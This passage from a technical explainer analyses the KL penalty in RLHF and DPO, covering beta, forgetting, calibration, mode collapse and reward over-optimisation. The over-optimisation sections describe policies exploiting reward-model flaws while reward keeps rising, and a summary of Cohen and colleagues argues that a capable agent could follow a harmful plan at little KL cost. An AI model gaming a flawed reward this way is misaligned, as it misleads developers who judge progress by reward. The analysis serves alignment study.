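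In practice, the policy would almost certainly never learn to produce it, because PPO learns only from responses the policy has sampled, and a response this rare has about a one in 500,000 chance of appearing in two million samples. The penalty alone would allow such responses in the trained model, but the sampling keeps them out.

### The X, Y, Z example at two values of beta

In the X, Y, Z example, with all pairs equally common in the comparisons, suppose the reference model produces X 50% of the time, Y 30% and Z 20%. The table shows the fitted rewards and the optimal policy for two values of beta, with the ratio to the reference probability in brackets.

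| Response | Reward | Reference | Policy at beta 1 | Policy at beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.24 | 0.50 | 0.52 (1.04) | 0.07 (0.15) |
| Y | 1.55 | 0.30 | 0.42 (1.41) | 0.93 (3.09) |
| Z | 0 | 0.20 | 0.06 (0.30) | nearly 0 |

Y has the highest Borda count and the highest reward, but at a beta of 1 the policy still produces X more often. The reference model favours X over Y by 5 to 3, and Y's reward lead of 0.31 is too small to reverse that. Y becomes the most common response only when beta is below about 0.6.

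The ratios in brackets do follow the Borda order at both settings, with Y first, X second and Z last. Halpern and colleagues state the general result that a response with a higher Borda count has a higher ratio of trained to reference probability, though it isn't necessarily more probable. So we can't infer the raters' collective ranking from how often a trained model gives each answer, because a common answer may have been common before training.

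Beta can also determine whether a response gains or loses probability. At a beta of 1, X's reward is slightly above the threshold of 1.20, so its probability rises a little. At a beta of 0.1, the threshold is 1.43, which is above X's reward, so X loses most of its probability to Y.

The reference model can also influence the result through the responses that raters compare. If developers sample those responses from the reference model, Z makes up 20% of them, which is the share at which X and Y tie on Borda count. X and Y therefore get the same reward and keep their 5 to 3 odds at every beta. At a beta of 0.1, the policy gives X about 62% of the time and Y about 38%. With the same raters, reference model and beta but evenly spread comparisons, it gave Y 93% of the time.

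### Divided raters leave the policy closer to the reference

When raters compare only two responses, the reward lead of $a$ over $b$ is the log-odds of their preference, so the formula becomes

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\left(\frac{P(a \succ b)}{P(b \succ a)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The next table gives the factor by which training multiplies the reference odds.

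| Share of raters who prefer a | Reward lead | Factor at beta 1 | Factor at beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 1.2 | 7.4 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 2.3 | about 4,800 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 9 | about 3.5 billion |

The closer the vote, the closer the policy stays to the reference model, whether the raters are careless, torn or split into opposing camps.

Staying near the reference model is sensible when raters are careless, because their votes contain little information. It is harder to defend when raters are divided. Suppose half of them firmly prefer one answer to a contested question, half firmly prefer the other, and the reference model gives the first answer 90% of the time. The optimal policy will also give the first answer 90% of the time, so the people who wrote or chose the reference model's training examples have settled the matter.

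Developers remove this effect when they keep only the majority's choice for each pair. A 55% majority then looks unanimous, so the policy moves much further from the reference model than the vote justifies.

### Forgetting with and without the penalty

These results describe the idealised optimum. In a real training run, other parts of the procedure can also keep a model close to its starting point, so the penalty isn't necessarily why a trained model retains an ability.

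The main alternative explanation is on-policy training, in which the model learns from responses it has just written. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) instead trains a model to imitate a fixed set of answers, which may look nothing like its own. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two without any KL penalty, training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on maths, science questions and software tool use. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO, a variant of PPO that scores each response against others to the same prompt, and rewarded only success. As the GRPO models improved at the new task, their scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed, while SFT models that improved as much lost a good deal of their earlier ability.

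To find out why, they compared four training methods on the science task. Two used the model's own samples and two used fixed data, and one method in each pair included incorrect answers as negative examples. Models trained on their own samples forgot little. Models trained on fixed data forgot more, including the one trained with SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses no reference model. Training on the model's own samples therefore reduced forgetting, with or without negative examples.

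Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, tested the penalty by training Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 8 billion parameters with GRPO, once with a beta of 0.05 and once with no penalty. Both versions improved about equally on the new task and forgot about equally elsewhere, except when Llama models trained on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. The difference between GRPO and SFT was much larger. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on general-knowledge questions, SFT on a larger model's answers lowered its average accuracy on other tasks by 38.5 percentage points, while GRPO did not lower it. SFT caused far less forgetting when the researchers replaced its training data with fresh samples from the model at the start of each pass.

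Developers of reasoning models have often dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, omits it because the model has to move far from its starting point to learn long chains of reasoning. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) found that removing it from GRPO changed a small Qwen3 model's benchmark scores little. The paper attributes this to the model staying near its starting point anyway, but similar scores are only indirect evidence of that.

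### Why this may not carry over to RLHF

The experiments without a penalty all used tasks where a program can check the answer, so the reward has very few levels, usually one for right and one for wrong. Many policies can then earn the maximum reward. Suppose the reference model gives the right answer in words 30% of the time, gives it in digits 10% of the time, and is wrong otherwise. Any policy that always gives the right answer, in any mix of words and digits, earns the maximum reward.

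Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, on-policy training without a penalty ends at the perfect policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. In the example, this policy uses words 75% of the time and digits 25%, which preserves the original 3 to 1 odds. As beta approaches zero, the formula for $\pi^*$ gives the same policy, so for a right-or-wrong reward, on-policy training without a penalty preserves the same things as training with a very weak one.

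A reward model fitted to human preferences rarely gives two responses exactly the same score. Normally one response has the highest reward, and the only policy that maximises the average reward is the one that always gives that response. The theorem still applies, but this policy is the closest optimal policy to the reference model only because there is no other, and it keeps none of the reference model's odds. An RLHF run without a KL penalty may stay near its reference model because it stops early, but only the penalty makes the optimum itself depend on the reference model's odds.

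*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026) reports RLHF results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had already undergone SFT. The model scored 59.6% on IFEval before it was trained against a reward model. Afterwards it scored 47.0% with the default KL penalty and 44.1% without it, so the penalty prevented only about 3 of the 15.5 points of loss.

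Changing the update rule helped much more. The standard algorithm, like PPO, limits each update by removing the incentive to move a response's probability outside a set range. The researchers replaced this cut-off with a smooth penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its previous version. The model then scored 55.6% on IFEval with the KL penalty against the reference model and 54.2% without it. The new rule also reduced the drop in performance on a set of general benchmarks from 12–16% to 4–5%.

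The result covers one model at one default setting, and a larger beta might have preserved more. But Ouyang and colleagues similarly found that raising beta in InstructGPT's training restored lost abilities less well than mixing in GPT-3's original training data. Together the two studies suggest that, at the strengths developers use, the penalty is fairly weak protection for abilities that the reward doesn't measure. The Llama 3 model lost much more of its earlier ability than the models in the GRPO experiments. The difference in rewards is a plausible reason, but the studies differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

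### Does KL divergence predict forgetting?

Using the KL penalty to protect a model's abilities assumes that a model close to its reference in KL divergence will keep them. Shenfeld and colleagues found strong support for this in a small experiment. They trained a simple network to recognise both handwritten digits and items of clothing, then trained it further only on whether a digit was odd or even. The KL divergence on the digit task accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, whichever training method they used. When they used SFT with the set of correct labels closest to the network's original behaviour, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. In their language models, KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

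They measured the divergence of the original model from the trained one, whereas the RLHF penalty uses the opposite direction. In the small experiment the RLHF direction did almost as well, at 93%.

Later results are less consistent. Chen and colleagues found that the relationship did not always hold. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one data set but often a negative one on another, though each comparison used only six trained models. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning had a larger KL divergence than an SFT model but kept more of its earlier skill, and its internal circuits had changed less.

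Part of the difficulty may be that the penalty applies only to training prompts. The average divergence on those prompts doesn't determine how the model behaves on others, and the penalty doesn't measure changes in abilities that the training prompts never call for.

SFT does not always cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning, either. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning strengthens all of the starting model's strategies that work on the training problems, while SFT strengthens only those its teacher demonstrates. Its experiments mostly support this, but on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, a Qwen3 model trained by SFT beat the models trained by reinforcement learning. The teacher was another Qwen3 model, so its answers were probably close to what the student would have written.

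### Calibration

Preference training often fails to preserve calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time on questions where it is 70% confident. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured confidence by asking a model the same question many times and grouping the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. They took the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence.

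In tests of models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions, base models, which have learned only to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Instruction-trained models were not reliably calibrated in any style of answer. The base and SFT versions of Mistral-7B were better calibrated than the DPO version.

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute base models' good calibration to their training loss. If a model were 70% confident but right only 60% of the time, it could lower this loss by giving its top answer less probability, and training tends to find such easy improvements. The RLHF objective has no such incentive. Its KL penalty keeps the policy near a model that may be calibrated, but overconfidence can still increase the reward.

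The formula for $\pi^*$ implies that a small difference in reward can destroy calibration, even when the policy is perfectly optimised with the KL penalty in place. Suppose the reference model gives one answer 70% of the time, and such answers are correct 70% of the time. If the reward model scores that answer 0.2 points higher than the alternatives because it sounds more plausible, then at a beta of 0.1 the optimal policy gives it 95% of the time. If the reward doesn't depend on correctness, such answers are still correct only 70% of the time.

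*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared training methods on the same data, starting from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. SFT gave well-calibrated confidence, while GRPO and DPO with a beta of 0.05 made calibration worse. The DPO data paired each correct answer with a random wrong label or an empty response, so the correct answer always won. Such one-sided comparisons reward increasing confidence, and data from raters who disagree should reward it less.

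Reward is only one cause of miscalibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes part of it to the conversational format, because instruction-trained models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. It also attributes part to benchmarks that score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, which makes guessing the better strategy.

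## What the KL penalty permits

The KL penalty does not rule out any output that the reference model could produce. It is an average, and whether it prevents a behaviour depends on how much the behaviour adds to the penalty and how much it raises the reward.

### The cost of a rare event

Suppose the reference model insults the user with probability $p$, and a new policy does so with probability $q$. Within each kind of response, insulting or polite, the policy keeps the reference model's proportions. The divergence is then

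$$\mathrm{KL} = q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The table gives the cost when the reference model insults the user once in 10,000 responses.

| New probability | KL divergence in nats | Penalty at beta 0.1, in points of reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0014 | 0.00014 |
| 1% | 0.036 | 0.0036 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.060 |
| 50% | 3.9 | 0.39 |
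| 100% | 9.2 | 0.92 |

Making the insult a hundred times as common, from 0.01% to 1% of responses, produces a KL divergence of less than 0.04 nats, because 99% of the responses are still polite. Making it certain produces a divergence of 9.2 nats. This figure rises slowly for rarer events, reaching 13.8 nats for an event with an initial probability of one in a million.

These penalties are small compared with the rewards that ordinary majorities in the preference data produce. If the reference model favours one response over another by 10,000 to 1, the second needs a reward $\beta\log 10{,}000$ higher to become equally common. The Bradley–Terry model converts that difference into a win rate.

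| Beta | Reward lead needed | Win rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 99.99% |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 71.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.46 | 61.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.092 | 52.3% |

At a beta of 1, the raters would have to be almost unanimous to cancel the ten-thousandfold difference. At 0.1, a majority of 71.5% cancels it, and at 0.01 a narrow majority is enough.

Some departures from the reference model incur a smaller KL penalty than one might expect, because a language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The divergence of a whole response is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so a policy that makes one unusual choice and then continues as the reference model would is penalised only for that choice. If the choice has a probability of one in 10,000 under the reference model and the policy always makes it, the divergence is 9.2 nats, whether the response runs to ten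 tokens or a thousand.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) illustrates the averaging with a simulation. The reference distribution is a bell curve, and the policy places 5% of its outputs six units away, where the reference has almost none. When the policy had otherwise barely changed, this cluster raised the divergence from 0.04 to 0.75 nats, which is easy to notice. When harmless changes already accounted for 2.0 nats, the same cluster raised the total to 2.6. A test on 2,048 samples could still detect the difference, but only by comparing the run with one that lacked the cluster. The divergence the cluster added was proportional to its share of outputs, so a rarer cluster would be harder to detect.

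### Costs in real training runs

Training can move a policy far enough from the reference model to make rare responses common. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a KL divergence of 0.05 for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained with a beta of 0.1, and 0.01 with a beta of 1. These are almost certainly averages per token, since the entropies reported beside them are also far too small for whole responses. The responses averaged 131 and 108 tokens, so the totals are roughly 6.5 nats and 1 nat per response. With a divergence of 6.5 nats, the probability of a response could rise from 1 in 10,000 under the reference model to about three in four under the trained policy.

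For comparison, one can draw $n$ responses from the reference model and keep the highest-scoring one, without any training. This produces a KL divergence from the reference model of $\log n - (n-1)/n$ if there are no ties, which is 5.2 nats for $n = 500$.

The Llama model's divergence does not necessarily reflect a harmful change, since many small changes of wording and length can add up to the same total as one large change. Lambert says in *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models that practitioners watch the divergence during training because a very large value usually indicates a bug or a broken model. But always giving the one-in-10,000 response on only one prompt in a thousand would add just 0.009 nats to the average.

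With a fixed beta, the optimal policy weighs reward against divergence separately for each prompt, so misbehaviour on a rare prompt isn't penalised any less relative to its reward. If beta is instead adjusted to meet a target for the average divergence, how far the policy can move on one prompt depends on the others. In some of their runs, Ziegler and colleagues used a controller that raised beta when the divergence was above a target and lowered it when it was below, by at most 2% per update. If most prompts need little change, the controller lowers beta, and the policy can move further on the rest.

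### The limit as beta goes to zero

As beta approaches zero, the optimal policy keeps only the highest-reward responses. In the X, Y, Z example with evenly spread comparisons, the limiting policy always gives Y. The reference model gives Y 30% of the time, so the divergence is only $\log(1/0.3)$, or 1.2 nats.

In general, if the reference model produces top-scoring responses with probability $m$, the divergence approaches $\log(1/m)$ as beta goes to zero. This is finite, so the penalty, beta times the divergence, also goes to zero. Near this limit, the reference model affects the optimum in only two ways. It excludes responses to which it gives zero probability, and it determines how probability is divided among responses that tie for the top score.

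Setting beta to exactly zero removes both effects. Any mixture of the top-scoring responses is then optimal, so the result of training depends on the optimiser, the starting point and when the developers stop.

### Concentration on one answer

A policy trained on divided opinions can end up expressing only one of them. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, calculate this effect for two answers that the reference model gives equally often. If 80% of raters prefer the first answer and beta is 0.1, the optimal policy gives it 99.9999% of the time, because the raters' 4 to 1 odds are raised to the power 1/beta, which is 10. They put the usual range of beta at 0.01 to 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100.

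They add that the same process removes harmless variety, for example by making a model choose one of two synonyms nearly all the time even though people have no strong preference. An exactly even split leaves the reference model's odds unchanged, but at a beta of 0.01, a 52% majority multiplies the odds of the preferred word by about 3,000.

Xiao and colleagues consider how the optimum can favour the reference model's preferred response as well as the raters'. They want the policy to match the raters by giving each response with probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, so that if 70% of people prefer the first of two answers, the model gives it 70% of the time. The standard RLHF optimum does this only when beta is 1 and the reference model gives all responses equal probability. In this example, if the reference model gives the first answer 90% of the time, the optimum at a beta of 1 gives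 it 95% of the time. The paper calls the extreme case preference collapse, where the reference model favours one answer so strongly that the minority's answer practically disappears.

Xiao and colleagues checked whether reference models are that lopsided by generating two responses to each prompt and comparing their probabilities. One response was usually far more probable than the other under the reference model, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length explains much of the imbalance, since every extra token lowers a response's probability.

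That explanation also weakens the evidence. Two strings that express different opinions can differ enormously in probability even if the model expresses both opinions equally often, because each opinion can be worded in a vast number of ways. Showing that minority opinions collapse would require adding up the probabilities of all the responses that express each opinion.

### Experiments on collapse

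GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the objective itself produces mode collapse, where a model gives one kind of good answer and neglects the others. They describe a beta of 0.001 as common. At that setting, if two responses are equally likely under the reference model, a reward that is 0.1 higher makes one more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other.

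Their theory also predicts which of two answers will win. In a small simulation, one answer had a reward of 0.75 and the other a reward of 1, but the reference model gave the first answer nearly seven times as often. Setting the two final probabilities equal gives a crossover at

$$\beta = \frac{1 - 0.75}{5.95 - 4.05} \approx 0.13$$

where 4.05 and 5.95 are the negative logs of the reference probabilities. The trained policy did switch from the familiar answer to the better one as beta fell from 0.15 to 0.10.

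They then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model, to output 1 or 2 at random. Both answers earned full reward if correctly formatted. Across a range of betas and random seeds, the model ended up giving only one answer in all but one run, usually 1, which it had favoured from the start.

The formula doesn't fully explain this result. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the starting model's odds of answering 1 rather than 2. It therefore predicts a lasting bias toward 1, with 2 disappearing only if the model almost never said it to begin with. It doesn't predict that any run would settle on 2. Training itself must have concentrated the answers further, perhaps because an answer that happens to appear more often in early samples is also reinforced more.

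*SAGE* (2026) describes a related problem in training on questions with checkable answers. Rare but correct lines of reasoning stay rare relative to common ones, and GX-Chen and colleagues point out that lowering beta does not help.

Their test with a learned reward model is closer to RLHF, and it showed a less clear loss of variety. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on open-ended chat prompts with two standard algorithms. The average number of distinct kinds of answer fell from 4.01 to 3.96 with one and to 3.88 with the other, both changes well within the margin of error of about 0.25. A measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.22 to 0.19, while a measure of variety in wording rose. The formula may describe the optimum correctly, and a training run of ordinary length may stop well short of it.

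### Does the penalty cause collapse or prevent it?

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty, but other papers credit the penalty with preventing it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a policy with a KL penalty cannot collapse, because every response with nonzero probability under the reference model keeps a nonzero probability. In the 80% example, the minority's answer keeps a probability of one in a million. The theorem is correct, but it defines collapse so strictly that a model could avoid it and still never give any user the minority's answer.

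*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the reward term rather than the KL penalty. Maximising average reward pushes all the probability onto the best response, and the penalty only opposes that push. This describes the effects of the two terms more accurately, because for fixed rewards, raising beta always moves the optimum toward the reference model.

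The case against the penalty is that one coefficient does two jobs. The divergence splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big]}_{\text{cross-entropy}} \;-\; \underbrace{\Big(-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi(y)\big]\Big)}_{\text{entropy}}$$

The cross-entropy term in the KL penalty discourages responses to which the reference model assigns low probability, and the entropy term rewards variety. Beta scales both terms, so raising it to get more variety also strengthens the pull toward the reference model's typical responses, and lowering it to weaken that pull reduces variety. Slocum and colleagues propose giving each term its own coefficient.

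Another common explanation is that this direction of KL divergence is "mode-seeking". The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says this lets a policy concentrate on one likely kind of response and ignore the others, although it also credits this property with preserving a model's earlier knowledge. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the idea comes from fitting simple distributions, such as one bell curve to a target with two peaks. A language model is flexible enough to match both peaks, so the result depends on whether the optimal policy has two peaks. They show that the opposite direction of KL can also lead to a single peak.

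### Is matching the raters the right standard?

Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a pure entropy bonus, which they prove is essentially the only regulariser that makes the optimal policy match the raters. Applied directly, it stopped a 1.3-billion-parameter model from writing readable text. The model's perplexity, a measure of how improbable its text is, rose from about 7 to 2,344. An entropy bonus spreads probability over all possible strings of tokens, and nearly all of them are meaningless. The researchers had to bring back the reference model to penalise responses to which it assigned low probability.

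With that correction, the gap between the model's preferences and the reward model's fell by 29% for the Llama 2 model and 41% for the smaller one. The gap was measured on pairs of individual strings, so this result has the same weakness as the evidence for collapse. The Llama 2 model's answers also grew from 108 tokens to 254.

Matching isn't always desirable, either. Xiao and colleagues want it only for prompts where the answer depends on opinion. Slocum and colleagues found that their method worked best somewhere between standard training and full proportionality, which they suggest may be due to noisy data. If raters disagree because they were careless, giving extra weight to the majority removes some of their mistakes.

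Pooling raters who disagree causes a further problem. In the X, Y, Z example, 60% of people rank X first and the rest rank Y first, but a policy proportional to $e^{r(y)}$ gives X only 38% of the time, Y 51%, and Z, which is nobody's first choice, 11%. The policy matches the fitted Bradley–Terry model, but that model does not describe this population's preferences accurately.

### Over-optimising a wrong reward

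Rafailov and colleagues justified the penalty partly as protection against errors in the reward model. But the divergence depends on how unlikely a response is under the reference model, which is only loosely related to the size of the reward model's error on that response.

Suppose half of the reference model's ordinary responses are worth 0 and half are worth 1, and the reward model scores them correctly. One response in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the reward model, which gives it 2 points although its true value is −3. The table shows the optimal policy at several values of beta.

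| Beta | Share of flawed responses | Average reward | Average true value | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.04% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 2.9% | 1.02 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 81.5% | 1.82 | −2.26 | 7.2 |

At first, reward and true value rise together because the policy is replacing poor ordinary responses with good ones. As β falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the flawed responses come to dominate the policy's output. The average reward keeps rising, so a developer who watched only the reward would think the policy was steadily improving.

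Over-optimisation occurs when a policy's reward-model score keeps rising while the quality of its responses falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true scores. They then trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimised policies against those. The true score typically rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. In their experiments, adding a KL penalty did not improve the true score at a given divergence, so it worked much like stopping training earlier.

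That is still useful if developers know how far to optimise. In the table, a beta of 0.2 gives a better policy than either the reference model or a beta of 0.1. But finding that value requires an independent measure of quality, such as new human judgements of the trained model.

The same argument applies when the reward model has no statistical error. In the college example, 80% of users prefer an answer without information about the Pell Grant, although including it has the higher average utility. If raters compare only those two answers, a reward model trained on unlimited data scores the less useful one higher by $\log 4$, or 1.39 points. At a beta of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies that answer's odds by about a million. A reference model that includes the information half the time provides an average utility of 1.6, while the optimal policy provides almost none. Halpern and colleagues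 warn more generally that an aggregation error that looks minor in the reward can become large in the policy.

### When the penalty protects against errors

Whether the penalty can control errors depends on how often the reference model produces responses with very large ones. Write the reward as $r = u + e$, where $u$ is true value and $e$ is error. Suppose that, over the reference model's responses, the two are independent and follow bell curves with variances $s_u^2$ and $s_e^2$. The optimal policy then raises the average of each in proportion to its variance:

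$$\Delta u = \frac{s_u^2}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta e = \frac{s_e^2}{\beta}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \frac{s_u^2 + s_e^2}{2\beta^2}$$

If the variances are equal, half of every gain in reward is a gain in true value, and true value keeps rising as beta falls. Very large errors are so rare here that shifting probability towards them would add more to the KL penalty than to the reward.

These formulas may also explain why Anthropic researchers found in 2022 that reward during RLHF training rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence. Korbak and colleagues listed this pattern as unexplained by their Bayesian account. If rewards are normally distributed under the reference model, the optimal policy's gain in reward is proportional to $1/\beta$ and its divergence to $1/\beta^2$, so across values of beta the gain is proportional to the square root of the divergence. This is only a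 possible explanation, because a training run at one beta needn't pass through the optimal policies for other values.

A policy can gain a large reward with little KL divergence if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the chance of an error of at least $t$ is $1/t^2$. The reference model then produces an error of at least a million points in one response in $10^{12}$. A policy that produces such responses 0.1% of the time, and otherwise copies the reference model, has a divergence of only 0.02 nats, but its average reward rises by at least 1,000 points. It is hardly more useful than the reference model because nearly all its responses are unchanged.

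When reward errors are heavy-tailed, the policy can produce larger errors at lower frequencies, pushing the average reward arbitrarily high while the divergence approaches zero. No positive beta prevents this. It doesn't work when the errors are normally distributed, because an error of ten standard deviations then has a probability of about $10^{-23}$. Producing such errors 0.1% of the time would add about 0.05 nats to the divergence and raise the average error by only 0.01 standard deviations.

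Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general versions of both results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is light-tailed, optimal policies achieve arbitrarily high true value as the penalty weakens. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high reward without being any better than the reference model.

They also measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. This is reassuring about that failure, though the models date from 2024 or earlier. But light tails are not enough to protect the policy. The flawed responses in the earlier table have an error of only 5 points and still ruin the policy at a beta of 0.1, because the error is largest where the true value is lowest. The bell-curve calculation excludes this case by assuming that error and value are independent.

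### Behaviour the reference model finds plausible

The third problem is that staying close to a model of human behaviour doesn't guarantee that a policy will avoid acts a trustworthy person would refuse to do. It would if the reference model's probabilities were that person's own, because an act the person would never perform would have zero probability and therefore incur an infinite penalty.

A language model only predicts what people write. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that the difference between such predictions and what people would actually do matters most for capable systems. A good predictor that has seen limited data must allow for many ways a person might act, especially in situations unlike any in its data. It therefore gives some probability to acts that the person would never perform.

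A simple inequality shows how cheap those acts can be. Suppose the predictor is a weighted mixture of hypotheses about the person, and one of them, with weight $w$, is that the person would follow some harmful plan from now on. The predictor gives any sequence of actions at least $w$ times the probability that the plan gives it, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{plan}\,\|\,\text{predictor}) \;\le\; \log\frac{1}{w}$$

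If $w$ is 1%, following the plan adds at most 4.6 nats of KL divergence, however long the plan lasts. Each further step adds less, because the steps already taken raise the probability the predictor assigns to the hypothesis. In a long task, the reward can keep accumulating while the divergence stays below this limit.

Cohen and colleagues use algorithmic information theory, which measures the length of the shortest program that can describe something, to argue that simple plans get larger weights. An agent could also steer into an unfamiliar situation, where the predictor's training data provide little evidence against a simple harmful plan. One unusual action might be enough, and the agent would incur the KL penalty for that rare event only once.

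The argument is about what the penalty allows, and a policy would follow such a plan only if the reward favoured it. It also assumes an ideal Bayesian predictor and an optimiser that can find the plan. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the systems of 2024 were too weak to fail in exactly this way. They fine-tuned a language model with reinforcement learning and describe the results as evidence that the theory is plausibly relevant in practice.

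A reference model fine-tuned on careful examples should give harmful acts less probability than one trained only on web text, which increases the KL penalty for making those acts likely. But the penalty grows only with the logarithm of an act's rarity under the reference model. If an act is a thousand times rarer, making it certain adds another 6.9 nats of KL divergence, which is 0.69 points of reward at a beta of 0.1. To exclude an act altogether, developers need a separate rule or a reward that reliably penalises it.

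### Which recipes still use the penalty

Many developers of reasoning models dropped the KL penalty, and developers of agents that use tools are now doing the same. The developers of GLM-5, an open-weight model released in 2026, removed it to speed up improvement. Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference model. According to Lambert's survey of published methods, developers who keep the penalty have mostly replaced the adjustable beta of 2019 with a small fixed one.

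TMax, a 2026 recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, is more informative because its developers, who include Lambert, measured the trade-off. A small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set beta to zero, which removes the penalty. But Lambert gives a fixed beta of 0.05 as the current setting in open-instruct, an open-source training library, although at least one public run with that library used zero.

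Lambert argues that checkable rewards, which most of these recipes use, are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. This is another reason not to assume that developers can safely drop the penalty when training against a reward fitted to human preferences. The survey also covers only developers who publish their methods.

On long tasks with many tool calls, training can become unstable when the program that generates text differs slightly from the model being updated. In TMax, this instability was absent below five turns and grew after about ten. Newer methods therefore ignore updates on tokens where the program and the model differ too much. This limits how far the current policy can move from the version that produced the latest samples, but not how far it can move from the original model, since many small steps in one direction can add up to a large change.

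## Where DPO optimises something different from RLHF

DPO and RLHF produce the same policy from the same comparisons if the comparisons cover every response, the number of votes is unlimited, and the policy can represent any probability distribution. This holds even when raters disagree. Real training meets none of these conditions, and the two methods can produce different policies when any one of them fails.

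### Turning a policy back into a reward

The RLHF optimum multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and divides by a constant, $Z$, so the reward is

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$$

This formula returns the reward for which a policy $\pi$ is optimal, as long as $\pi$ gives positive probability to the same responses as the reference model. This implicit reward is $r_\pi(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$. Multiplying $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ by $e^{r_\pi(y)/\beta}$ gives back $\pi(y)$, and these probabilities already add up to 1, so $\pi$ is the optimal policy for $r_\pi$. If we ignore constants added to every reward, these policies and rewards correspond one to one.

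RLHF finds the reward with the lowest logistic loss, then converts it into a policy. DPO searches over policies directly, scoring each by the logistic loss of its implicit reward. Both methods therefore compare the same candidates by the same loss and end at the same policy.

This argument holds even if the raters have different rewards. Both methods then find the same best-fitting compromise, and Shirali and colleagues prove that DPO's implicit reward then ranks responses by Borda count. In the X, Y, Z example with a beta of 1, the RLHF optimum produces X 52% of the time, Y 42% and Z 6%. The implicit rewards of that policy are 0.03, 0.34 and −1.21, each 1.21 less than the fitted rewards of 1.24, 1.55 and 0.

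Shirali and colleagues also identify the step at which DPO departs from maximising average utility. If the aim is to maximise average utility, the log-ratios of the best policy give the average utility gap between two responses. But the votes depend on the average of $\sigma(\text{gap})$ over raters, which DPO treats as $\sigma$ of the average gap. In the earlier population, where half the raters value a 4 points above b and half are indifferent, the average gap is 2. If every rater had that gap, a would win 88% of the time, but it wins only 74%. DPO converts that win rate into a gap of 1.05, about half the true average.

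### When the policy cannot express the reward

A language model cannot represent every probability distribution over responses, because it has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO does in that case. If $\Pi$ is the set of policies the network can represent, DPO solves

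$$\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\sum_{\text{pairs } a,b} n(a,b)\; d\Big(P(a\succ b)\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(r_\pi(a)-r_\pi(b)\big)\Big)$$

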